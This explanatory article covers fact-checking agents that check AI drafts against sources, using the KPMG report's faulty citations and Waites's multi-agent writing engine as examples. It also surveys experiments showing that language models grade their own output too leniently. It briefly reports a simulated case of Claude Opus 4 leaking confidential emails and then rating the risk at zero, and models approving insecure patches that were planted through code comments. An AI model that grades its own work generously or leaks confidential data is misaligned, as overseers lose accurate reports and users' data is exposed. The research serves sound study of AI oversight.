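# Fact-checking agents with source access, and why language models judge their own text too kindly

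## What is a fact-checking agent with source access?

A fact-checking agent with source access is a language model that opens the documents behind a draft itself and checks the draft against them. Usually another language model wrote the draft. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and it becomes an agent when the software around it lets it take steps such as searching a folder or opening a file. Some AI writing systems use one agent to draft and another to check, and a draft goes forward only if the checking agent finds support for its contents in the sources. Developers divide the work because language models write as fluently without evidence as with it, and an invented figure or reference looks much like a real one.

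### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how companies around the world serve their customers. The report gives examples, country by country, of organisations that by its account were already using AI, often AI agents. These examples have 45 endnotes. For GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, investigators tried to find the source behind every note. Five notes pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 led to a real source but had a paraphrased title or an invented detail, and 12 were too vague to identify what they referred to.

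GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it profits from finding bad citations, and it inferred the use of AI from the pattern of the errors (people rarely paraphrase one title after another). But several of the organisations that KPMG had described also disputed the report when they spoke to the Financial Times, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. The bank UBS called the account of its AI agents "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways called its own "not accurate", and Transport for London called its own "misleading". By mid-June 2026, KPMG had withdrawn the report and begun an investigation, according to Constantin's *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026).

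A reader with the sources open would have caught a good deal of this. KPMG wrote that the East Japan Railway Company, JR East, used AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions. The matching source is a press release from 2019, years before such agents were on the market, and a single search of the page would have shown that it doesn't mention AI. In the source for the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" are people. According to KPMG, the Austrian electricity company Verbund had AI agents managing smart appliances and the charging of electric cars. The closest match for that citation is a press release about Verbund's venture-capital unit investing in a Swedish start-up, whose platform works at commercial and industrial scale, not in people's homes.

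Reading the endnotes without opening the sources would not have helped. The endnote for JR East gives the title as "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications", which sounds like a suitable source, but the press release is titled "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance". Anyone comparing the passage with its endnote would have found that they agreed, because both were wrong in the same way.

GPTZero also labelled how well the 33 traceable sources supported the passages that cited them: 12 did, 7 did in part and 14 did not. These labels are rough, since the investigators did not try to verify every claim. Five notes pointed accurately to a real source, but only one of those sources fully supported its passage. The other 11 fully supporting sources were cited in faulty notes. So a program that confirms that a reference exists has not shown that it supports the sentence, which requires reading the source.

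Sometimes it is enough to check that a cited source exists. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) covers a ruling by US federal judge Christopher Cooper on grant notices from the Department of Health and Human Services. Of the seven articles the notices cited, two appeared to be wholly invented and three were missing from the journals named. Cooper took this as a hallmark of AI-generated citations. Searching a library catalogue for the articles would have exposed most of these errors.

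### Generator, verifier and sources

The generator is the model that writes the draft, and the verifier is the model or agent that checks the draft's claims against evidence. A claim is a statement that evidence could support or contradict, such as "the bridge opened in 1932" but not "the bridge is a fine sight at dusk".

Source access means that the verifier can open the source documents itself, without relying on the generator's account of them. A verifier that receives only the draft and the generator's notes and reference list does not have source access. If the generator has misdescribed a source, this verifier can check the draft only against that misdescription, like the person comparing the JR East passage with its endnote.

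A verifier with source access brings passages from the sources into its context window and compares them with the draft. The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the software has loaded. A model also retains a great deal from its training, but it cannot reliably trace a remembered fact to the page it came from, so its memory is a poor substitute for a source. Because the window is limited in size, the verifier has to choose which parts of long sources to open, and it may choose badly.

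The generator's context window usually contains the history of the job, including earlier attempts and the reasoning behind them. A separate verifier can start without that history.

A draft can fail to match its sources in several ways, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. Suppose the only source is a town library's annual report, which records that visits rose from 40,000 in 2023 to 46,000 in 2024, and that in March 2024 the library began opening on Sundays.

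A fabrication is a claim, figure, quotation or reference that has no basis in the sources. For example, "In a survey of members, 91 per cent were satisfied with the library" would be a fabrication because the annual report contains no survey.

An unsupported inference starts from something in the sources but goes further than they justify, as in "Sunday opening brought the library 6,000 extra visits." The annual report includes both the rise in visits and the change of hours, but nothing in it connects them. The rise could have had another cause, such as a new school next door.

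An evidential gap is a claim that may be true but that the available sources neither support nor contradict. An example is "The library spent more on staff in 2024 than in 2023." This is quite likely, since the library had an extra day to cover, but the annual report has no staffing figures.

Each error needs a different repair. The survey has to be removed. The sentence about Sundays can be cut down to what the source supports, which is that visits rose by 6,000 in the year Sunday opening began. For the sentence about staff, somebody should look for the library's accounts or write in the draft that the figure is unknown. Unsupported inferences are probably the easiest of these errors to overlook, because a verifier that looks for matching words will find every part of the sentence in the source.

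The distinction between a fabrication and an evidential gap is less clear than the definitions suggest. In both cases the verifier searches and finds nothing, so it cannot tell whether the generator made the statement up or reproduced it imperfectly from its training data. The usual sign of a fabrication is that the draft presents something specific, such as a survey or a quotation, as if it were on record.

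### The Perseverance Composition Engine

William Waites of the University of Southampton gives the most explicit statement of this design in *Artificial Organisations* (February 2026). The paper describes the Perseverance Composition Engine, a system for writing documents. Its argument comes from the study of organisations. Companies and public bodies do not rely on every member being competent and honest. They get fairly dependable results from undependable people by dividing up duties and controlling who sees what. Waites proposes treating language models the same way.

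The engine has seven agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. Four do support work. They take requests from the user, route jobs, keep the catalogue of documents and condense histories too long for the context window. The other three, the Composer, the Corroborator and the Critic, do the writing and judging. The Critic is a quality reviewer (the table's term for an agent that judges argument, completeness and style).

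| Agent | Role | Can it open the sources? | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Generator | Yes | Writes the draft and revises it in the light of feedback |
| Corroborator | Verifier | Yes | Compares the draft's claims with the sources |
| Critic | Quality reviewer | No | Judges whether the draft is clear, coherent and does what the task required |

The Corroborator looks for fabrications, unsupported inferences and evidential gaps, then returns one of two verdicts, SUBSTANTIATED or FABRICATED. This verdict is a gate that a draft must pass before the next stage begins. A single unsubstantiated claim is enough for FABRICATED, so the label covers much more than what people would ordinarily call a fabrication. The sentence about Sunday opening would receive it, for example. The Composer also gets written feedback identifying the claims that lack support.

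The Critic does not see the sources. Waites reasons that a reviewer who knows that good evidence exists will tend to find a claim convincing even where the draft has done nothing to support it. The eventual reader has only the draft, and a Critic in the same position has to judge the argument as written.

The engine keeps the Critic from reading source documents by withholding the function it would need, where many systems would use an instruction such as "do not consult the source documents". A language model cannot open a file by itself. The surrounding software gives it a list of functions, the model writes a request for one of them, and the software runs the function and puts the result into the model's context window. In the engine, every document carries a visibility label, and source materials are labelled CANDIDATE. An agent needs a function called `candidate_document_list` to access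 them. The Composer and the Corroborator have it. The Critic has functions for listing public documents, drafts and feedback, but not this one, so it cannot request a source, however it interprets its instructions and whatever a user or a stray line in a draft tells it to do.

Withholding a function can guarantee that an agent does not read something, whereas an instruction works only as long as the model complies. Making sure that an agent does read something still depends on instructions. The Corroborator has the function it needs to open documents, but only its instructions lead it to open the right one and read far enough into it, which the fact-checking requires.

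The Critic's isolation from the sources may also be slightly incomplete. Waites writes in one place that the Critic receives only the draft and the task specification, but its listed functions include the one for feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports. If a report quotes a source, the Critic could in principle read the quotation there. If a source is well known, the Critic's underlying model may also have been trained on it.

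The engine drafted the paper from its own source code and the human contributors' notes, while Waites directed the work and corrected errors. This makes the paper a reasonable source for what each agent does, but a weaker one for how well the arrangement works.

### Human precedents

People have long separated writing from checking. Magazines such as *The New Yorker* employ fact-checkers who neither write nor edit the piece they check. Before publication, they go through it line by line, consult the writer's notes and documents, and call the people it describes. This way, someone who hasn't become attached to the story checks whether it is true. The practice is the closest precedent for the Corroborator, which must also go back to the source.

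Financial audits separate the people who prepare a company's accounts from the people who vouch for them. Managers have reasons to want good figures, so an outside auditor checks a sample of the entries against invoices, contracts and bank records. Organisations apply a similar rule internally, called separation of duties. The employee who approves a payment should not also record it and reconcile the bank statement, because someone who did all three could make a mistake or steal without a colleague noticing.

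The Critic is modelled on blind peer review, in which a journal hides the authors' names from reviewers so that a famous name or university does not sway them. Waites points out that blinding among people relies on their good behaviour, because a curious reviewer can often work out who wrote a manuscript, whereas software can enforce the restriction.

The analogy is weakest on independence, which is the main strength of human checking. An auditor is a different person from the bookkeeper, with different training and a licence they could lose. The engine's Composer and Corroborator have different instructions, functions and context window contents, but they come from the same family of models and may well share its blind spots.

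### What the design assumes

The case for such a system comes down to three propositions, and they can be true or false independently of one another.

One reason Waites gives for having a Corroborator with no stake in the draft's success is that language models judge their own drafts too favourably. In Waites's words, "generators interpret their own output generously". The paper treats this as a form of confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It assumes that models have this bias and does not test for it experimentally.

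Another claim is that a separate verifier with source access corrects the problem. This doesn't depend on whether generators judge their own text too kindly. Even if they do, a verifier running on a similar model might be just as lenient towards a draft that reads like its own. A generator with no bias would still make mistakes, and a second reading with the documents open would still catch a 2019 press release cited as evidence about AI agents.

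The remaining proposition is that a system should check facts before it reviews quality, as the engine does. A system could instead run both reviews at once, or settle the argument and the prose first and check the facts last, when no later edit can introduce a new error.

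## Why do language models judge their own work too kindly?

Waites gave the Perseverance Composition Engine a separate Corroborator partly on the assumption that a model judges its own draft generously. Practitioners have had the same impression, and Anthropic has remarked that agents praise their own work, but praise doesn't prove bias, since the work may be good. Experiments that separate bias from merit mostly support Waites, though the bias depends on how the text is presented, which matters for the design. Models become more lenient when their own text appears in the conversation as one of their earlier responses, while telling a model that it wrote the text has little effect on its ratings.

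A language model shows self-attribution bias when it rates the same output more favourably if the conversation presents it as the model's own. This differs from self-preference, which means favouring its own outputs when comparing them with those of others. Self-attribution bias is easier to establish because an experimenter can keep the output fixed and change only its apparent author, so the quality of the output cannot explain a change in the rating.

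### One patch in three formats

A chatbot conversation consists of user turns, which contain the user's requests and any text they paste in, and assistant turns, which contain what the model wrote. The software sends the model this whole record each time it responds, so an experimenter can move a piece of text from a user turn to an assistant turn and see what changes.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did this with models from the Claude, Gemini, Gemma and GPT families of 2024 and 2025 (they count ten models, but the paper lists eleven). In one of their main tests, a model received a bug report from a real software project and the relevant code, and wrote a patch. The project's own tests then determined whether the patch worked. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, to make wrong patches likely.

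The model also rated the patch for correctness. In the baseline format, the patch was in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. So the ratings put roughly one pair in a hundred in the wrong order at baseline,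 and roughly eleven in a hundred when GPT-5 wrote and rated each patch in the same turn.

The AUROC dropped because failing patches gained more points than working ones. If GPT-5 had added one point to every patch's rating, the order of the patches would have stayed the same, and so would the AUROC. The difference may be partly because a patch already rated 9 out of 10 has little room to rise. But the inflation is just as harmful to anyone relying on the ratings, because it is greatest for the failing patches, which a reviewer most needs to catch.

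Other tests gave similar results. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code to lure models into writing insecure patches, kept the cases where this worked, and asked the models whether to approve the result. In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It sometimes rated the risk of such a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 in the conversation where it had just sent the email. The opposite pattern, with a low rating in the new conversation and a high one in the original, was five to ten times rarer.

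The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had actually generated. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the formats that presented them as its own, AUROC stayed at 0.99. The problem is therefore easy to overlook, because a developer who tests a reviewing prompt on ready-made examples will see good results, then deploy it on the model's own work, where it does worse. There were exceptions, such as a set of computer-use scenarios the researchers had prepared in advance, where ratings shifted even though the model had not chosen the actions.

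Giving the model a larger reasoning budget did not reliably help. The researchers tested this only with Claude Sonnet 4 rating how harmful code was, so it is weak evidence about reasoning in general. The tasks were also short, and none of the main ones involved checking prose against source documents. Applying the result to a Composer reviewing its own report is therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because the effect appeared in work as different as code repair and office email.

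### Telling a model that it is the author

Where a text appears in the conversation seems to affect a model's rating of it more than a statement about who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues kept an insecure patch in the user's turn and varied whether they attributed it to the model itself, another model, or nobody in particular. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Moving a patch that the model had generated into the model's own turn shifted ratings much more, which suggests that models don't simply go easy on anything they take to be their own.

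A larger experiment by Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found an effect in the same direction. They showed 40 versions of various models the same proposed answers and changed one line, which credited the answer to the model itself, to another assistant or to no one. On a reliability scale from 1 to 7, an answer scored 0.105 points higher when credited to the model than when credited to another assistant. The difference is statistically clear but would rarely change a decision. In a companion test, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer, whether it was credited to the model or to another assistant, so the test was too easy to reveal a small difference in willingness to correct.

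*Who Flips?* (2026) reports a contrary result from an experiment in which seven models faced an argument against an answer they had just given. The models saw the argument either with no author named or with a label saying that they had produced it themselves in an earlier session. With the self-label, all seven abandoned their answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. So a label can matter, at least when the labelled text is an argument that the model has to weigh. But this label made the models less likely to keep the answer they had just given, which is unlike an author defending a draft.

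Labels had only a weak effect in the experiments, so there is little reason to expect much from leaving the draft in the generator's conversation and adding "imagine that a stranger wrote this". This would be easy for someone building a writing system to do, but the draft would still be in the assistant's turn.

### Errors that models leave standing

A model may also fail to notice that its work needs reviewing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests for this by planting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own turn. In a simple case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. A model will usually point out the mistake when it is in the user's message, but may end its turn without correcting it when the mistake is in its own.

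Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still arrives at the right answer. If a model recovers from 80 per cent of errors in the user's turn and 20 per cent of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75 per cent. Because the comparison uses identical errors, a gap means that the model had the knowledge to make a correction and did not use it.

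Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. The blind spot was 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, both commercial models.

The finding that models overlook two-thirds of the mistakes they could have corrected comes from errors that Tsui planted, and Tsui says explicitly that the figure does not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. When mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected were moved to the user's turn, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them. They therefore had the knowledge to catch at least that share. They may have been unable to catch the rest, or may have missed them for some other reason. Tsui also let the models carry on writing without asking them to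 check the error in their own turn, so the blind spot mainly measures a failure to start checking, whereas Khullar and colleagues measured how leniently a model checks when asked to.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had little or no blind spot. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, recovered from slightly more errors in its own turn than in the user's on school-level maths problems (91.6 against 88.9 per cent). An older view of self-correction was more pessimistic. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) cites the usual reference for that view, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024), for the finding that self-correction without outside information can even make reasoning worse. Tsui's results suggest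 that this limitation was temporary. The models of that time had seldom seen self-correction in training, and models that have seen a lot of it do much better.

This seems to clash with the finding that a larger reasoning budget did not eliminate self-attribution bias. Both findings can hold if catching a slip in unfinished work and grading finished work are different skills. A reasoning model could then get good at correcting its errors partway through a calculation and still grade the completed result too generously.

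Guey and Bougault studied another skill, accepting a correction that someone else proposes. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capitals or including a certain word. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, and the program confirmed that the draft was at fault and that a small edit fixed it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation where it had written the draft. A different model made the same decision in a new session that contained the draft but not the conversation behind it.

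Across 85 drafts from four mid-range models, the author models rejected 15.3 per cent of the good edits and outside models rejected 20.4 per cent. If anything, the authors were more willing to accept correction, though the difference could easily be chance. In 38 of their 39 rejections, the authors objected to a flaw in the edit. One edit, for example, added a required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. The experiment was too small to exclude a gap of several percentage points, and the comparison is less reliable because the outside models came from different families with widely differing standards. Still, the result fits the other evidence reasonably well. Leniency does its harm when the author has to find a fault, but here somebody had already identified the fault and offered a repair, so the author only had to judge the repair.

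### When the favoured answer really is better

Research on self-preference has had more difficulty separating bias from merit. A model that ranks its own answer first in a field of eight may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues focused on this problem in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using tasks with checkable answers to distinguish deserved preference from undeserved. According to the summary in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), judges in that study tended to favour their own answers even when those answers were objectively worse, so merit explains some self-preference but not all of it.

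In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) controlled for answer quality by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers measured bias by taking an answer's average rank from the other seven models and subtracting the rank given by the model that wrote it. For example, if the other models ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias is one place.

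The bias averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight models, ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 shows why the correction for merit is necessary. It ranked its own answers above 99.4 per cent of the competition, but the panel as a whole also put Opus first by a wide margin, and its measured bias was 0.97 places, below the average. The smaller of the two Qwen models ranked its own answers above only 18.8 per cent of competitors, because they were the weakest in the field. It still ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did.

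The outside panel can be wrong, however, and the researchers had not completed their review by physicians. Suppose one model gives more weight than the others to citing guidelines. It will write answers that cite many guidelines and rank those answers highly, and the method will count this as bias even if the model is right about guidelines. The experiment reliably shows that models favour their own answers relative to other models' opinions, but not how often those opinions are correct.

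Computer code offers a firmer standard because researchers can run a program to see whether it passes a test. In one experiment, Pombal and colleagues asked twelve models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests. Among the tests that the programs failed, they counted how often each judge wrongly marked a test as passed. The following table gives the results for five of these judges.

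| Judge | Own failures marked as passed | Other families' failures marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was excellent at judging other models' code but poor at judging its own. Bias may not be the reason, since a strong programmer's mistakes could be subtle and hard for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared programs that the twelve judges as a group had found about equally hard to assess. GPT-5's ratio fell but remained between about 7 and 15, except among the easiest programs, where GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failures. They also compared GPT-5's programs with another strong model's on tests that both had failed, and the ratio was still between about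 5 and 12.

The bias was much smaller on other tasks. For simple instructions of the kind Guey and Bougault used, most ratios were close to 1 and only two were clearly above it. On medical conversations, where a majority vote of models had to serve as the correct answer, GPT-5 again favoured its own text, but both Llama models judged their own text more harshly than that of others. An average across language models is therefore a poor guide to the bias of the particular model someone plans to use.

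Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues introduced the most demanding control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They reasoned that a judge that cannot solve a problem will also struggle to recognise a wrong solution, no matter who wrote it. They therefore took questions the judge had answered worse than another model, and measured how likely the judge was to prefer its own answer to the better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a different model's inferior answer to the same question and repeated the measurement. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the first likelihood exceeded the second.

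Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported remained after subtracting the rate at which models favoured other models' wrong answers. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers 35.5 per cent of the time, but it favoured other models' wrong answers almost as often, leaving an excess of 0.3 points. Some larger models kept a substantial excess. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers 65.4 per cent of the time on the same exam, and 23.3 points remained after the subtraction.

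These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the models that Roytburg and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and many are small. The very large ratios in the table come from GPT-5 and a related open model, on code. Undeserved self-preference exists, but older studies exaggerated it, and it varies so much between models that a developer would have to measure it for the specific model they use.

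### What causes the leniency?

The subtraction by Roytburg and colleagues shows that much of the apparent self-preference comes from gaps in knowledge that affect both writing and checking. A model that misunderstands a question will write an answer that fits the misunderstanding, then approve it for the same reason. In the library example, a model that assumes any rise after a change was caused by that change will write that Sunday opening brought in 6,000 visits, and will find no error when it checks the sentence.

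Missing information cannot explain self-attribution bias, though. GPT-5 had the same information about a patch whether it appeared in the user's turn or its own, but rated it differently. If the problem is missing information instead, hiding the author or opening a new session will not help, because the new reader lacks the same information. The verifier needs information that the generator lacked or ignored, which the source documents provide.

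Language models may also favour their own text because it is familiar. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model, based on the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Text that the model might well have produced itself has low perplexity. According to the summary by Ansari and colleagues, Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges gave low-perplexity answers higher ratings than human evaluators did. If so, a model favours its own text because that text is unsurprising to it, rather than because the model wrote it.

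When Pombal and colleagues looked for this pattern, they found that self-preference was less closely associated with perplexity than with length or self-recognition. On medical conversations, self-preference did fall as the text became more surprising, as the theory predicts. On code and simple instructions, there were too few surprising texts for a firm conclusion. Familiar wording probably contributes, but it can't be the only cause, because self-attribution bias appeared in experiments where the wording never changed.

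Models may also favour their own text because they recognise its style. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models better at identifying their own summaries of news articles also favoured them more. Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern in code. When nine open models correctly identified a program as their own, they were 1.88 times as likely to overlook its failures as failures in programs from other model families. When they did not identify it, they were 0.72 times as likely to do so, which means they were stricter with their own program.

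A correlation like this does not show that recognition causes the favour. A program might have features that make it both easy for a model to identify and attractive to that model. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment on news summaries with their control, and found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own weaker summaries less than comparable ones by other models. The bias also doesn't seem to require knowing who the author is. When Ansari and colleagues printed the author's name on every answer, the average bias fell slightly, by about 0.09 places. If the bias depended on models identifying their own work, the names should have made that easier.

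A model may recognize its own text without doing anything like identifying the author. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes how Llama 3.1 70B processed responses that it and four other models had written. Its next-word predictions were more concentrated on a few options after its own text than after the others', and more concentrated after text in the assistant's turn than elsewhere. The base version of the model, before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, did not react differently to its own text and reacted only modestly to the formatting. The experiment shows that an assistant can respond to both authorship and position without being asked who wrote the text. It covered 20 prompts and measured predictions, not ratings, so it doesn't show that the model became more lenient.

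Position is central to the commitment explanation. People tend to defend a course of action they have chosen, and Khullar and colleagues suggest that something similar happens once a model has given an answer. This accounts for the gap between the baseline and the other formats. An experiment by Tsui also provides causal evidence that position matters. Tsui compared the internal activity of two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, when the same error was in the user's turn and when it was in their own, and found a consistent difference. When Tsui artificially shifted the activity towards the pattern for the user's turn, the models corrected more of the errors in their own turn, although the text had not changed.

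But commitment to an earlier turn isn't enough by itself, because in the code tests another model's patch often didn't benefit from being placed in the assistant's turn. Perhaps the text must both appear in the model's own turn and resemble what the model would have written. That would fit how Llama 3.1 70B reacted to authorship and to position, but no experiment has yet tested the combination directly. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a related mechanism, anchoring, in which the first output influences every later judgement, and recommends reviewing in a session that contains only the finished text.

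Developers also train assistants on human ratings, and raters like to hear that they are right. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) attributes sycophancy to training that rewards agreement over accuracy. A model trained to agree with users may also agree with itself.

The experiments mostly count against sycophancy as the explanation. In the baseline format, the patch arrives in the user's turn, where a sycophantic model should be gentlest, but models were harsher there. In Tsui's test, models correct a false statement more readily when it comes from the user than when it is their own. Sycophancy may well bias a review if the user has shown that they like the draft, but it doesn't explain why models are softer on themselves than on users.

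Another feature of training has better support: models rarely see an author make a mistake and then fix it, because developers and raters prefer polished answers. Tsui searched training data for words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "however". In five widely used collections of model answers, the typical example contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

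Tsui then trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. Its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent on average, and on school maths problems it fell from 97 to 35 per cent, although fewer than 2 per cent of the examples were mathematical. In models without any extra training, adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. This is strong evidence that models' failure to correct their own errors comes from the training data and is not built into language models. It is not known whether the same remedy would make a model grade its finished work more strictly, and there is reason for doubt because self-attribution bias persists in models that do reason.

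### Is this confirmation bias?

Waites calls generators' leniency toward their own text confirmation bias, a term from psychology. The standard survey of the subject in that field is Raymond Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias: A Ubiquitous Phenomenon in Many Guises* (1998). *CogBias* (2026) divides the bias into preferential seeking, interpretation and recall. Seeking and interpretation matter most for a fact-checking agent because it must choose which documents to open and decide what they mean.

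Writing about AI uses the term more loosely. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* uses it for a model's tendency to amplify the assumptions in a user's question. The belief being protected is then the user's, and the model need not have taken a position itself. This is closer to sycophancy than to an author's leniency toward their own work.

A human experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) comes closer to what Khullar and colleagues did. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. They then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Of those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer, so believing it was someone else's made them more discerning, not just more hostile.

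Like people, GPT-5 became better at telling good work from bad when its patch came from outside. A false statement about the author was enough to produce this effect in people, but such statements had very little effect on models, while the position of the text had a large one. An organisation can therefore make a human reviewer stricter by taking the name off a manuscript, but it seems more important to take the manuscript out of the conversation when the reviewer is a model.

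None of the experiments on self-attribution bias required models to look for evidence, so they didn't test whether models look for it in a biased way. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failing to Falsify*, using a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and has to find the hidden rule they follow. At each step the player states a guess, proposes three new numbers and learns whether those follow the rule. Somebody who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12, get a yes, and feel encouraged. But if the rule is just "increasing numbers", that test can't expose the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose it, because those numbers fit the rule but not the guess.

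The researchers divided the number of proposals that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. This ratio was below 1 in all eleven set-ups (three of the models played both with and without reasoning). For Qwen3 32B with reasoning it was 0.14, so only about one proposal in eight could have shown that the hidden rule was broader than the model's guess. Set-ups with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

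The behaviour was also fairly easy to change. One instruction was to construct a test that was opposite to the last one in some respect, and another was to track two complementary rules at once. In the six set-ups with reasoning, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent. Without reasoning, the instruction about two rules often made results worse. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge an old objection to calling such behaviour a bias. A test that fits the guess can still refute it when the true rule is narrower than the guess, so choosing such tests is sometimes sensible. It was a poor strategy here because the hidden rules were mostly broad.

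Biased seeking and lenient reading can also occur together, as they did in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026). The agents could search a collection with equal amounts of evidence for a right answer and a wrong one. Before the search, the researchers gave the agents a hypothesis, presented as either the user's suggestion or the agent's own. A wrong hypothesis lowered the worst-affected agent's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points, mostly because the agent gave the wrong answer rather than because it became hesitant.

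Some of that damage arose because a wrong hypothesis could make an agent less likely to open the opposing documents. Even when one agent did open opposing evidence, it still appeared to adopt the planted hypothesis 45 per cent of the time. Telling agents to look for contrary evidence, or to open at least one source for each candidate answer, could lead them to open more of it without making their answers more accurate. The design cannot show whether agents trust their own hypotheses more than a user's, because the two kinds differed in content as well as origin.

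"Confirmation bias" therefore fairly describes how some models search, but only loosely describes how they grade their own drafts. Waites's sentence about generators is a claim about interpretation, and the evidence behind it shows what is more precisely called self-attribution bias. The search experiment is also a warning for verifiers, because an agent with source access can open the document that contradicts a draft but still has to read it without favoring the draft.

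## How does the verifier check a draft against its sources?

A verifier splits a draft into claims, restores the context each claim needs, finds relevant source passages, decides what those passages establish, and tells the generator what is missing. Waites only outlines how the Corroborator does this. Researchers who build automated fact-checkers have studied the steps more closely and found that a mistake at one step often goes unnoticed at the next.

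The invented library's annual report records that visits rose from 40,000 in 2023 to 46,000 in 2024, and that the library began opening on Sundays in March 2024. A draft based on this report might read: "Visits to the library rose by 15 per cent in 2024. It began opening on Sundays that March, which brought in 6,000 extra visits. In a survey, 91 per cent of members were satisfied."

### Splitting the draft into claims

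The sentence about Sundays makes two claims, since the library could have changed its hours without gaining any visits. If the verifier treats them as one claim, it may find evidence for the change of hours and approve the whole sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a statement with several parts was not split, the model tended to mark it as supported on partial evidence.

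Some sentences contain nothing to check. *RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) describes a system that writes long reports from confidential documents on an organisation's own computers. Its checker discards transitional and stylistic sentences before it extracts claims. Without such a filter, a verifier may treat examples and hypotheticals as claims and penalise a draft unfairly, according to *DecMetrics* (2025).

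The filter can also discard claims that need checking. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to check research reports written by AI agents, excludes opinions. One report called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects in unpredictable conditions. A filter could wrongly classify this as an opinion and leave it unchecked, but an expert treated it as a claim about the state of the field and marked it inconclusive because recent surveys don't establish it.

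Splitting too finely causes a different problem. "Sunday opening brought in 6,000 extra visits" could be split into "the library opened on Sundays" and "the library had 6,000 extra visits". The annual report supports both statements, but the claim that Sunday opening caused the extra visits has been lost.

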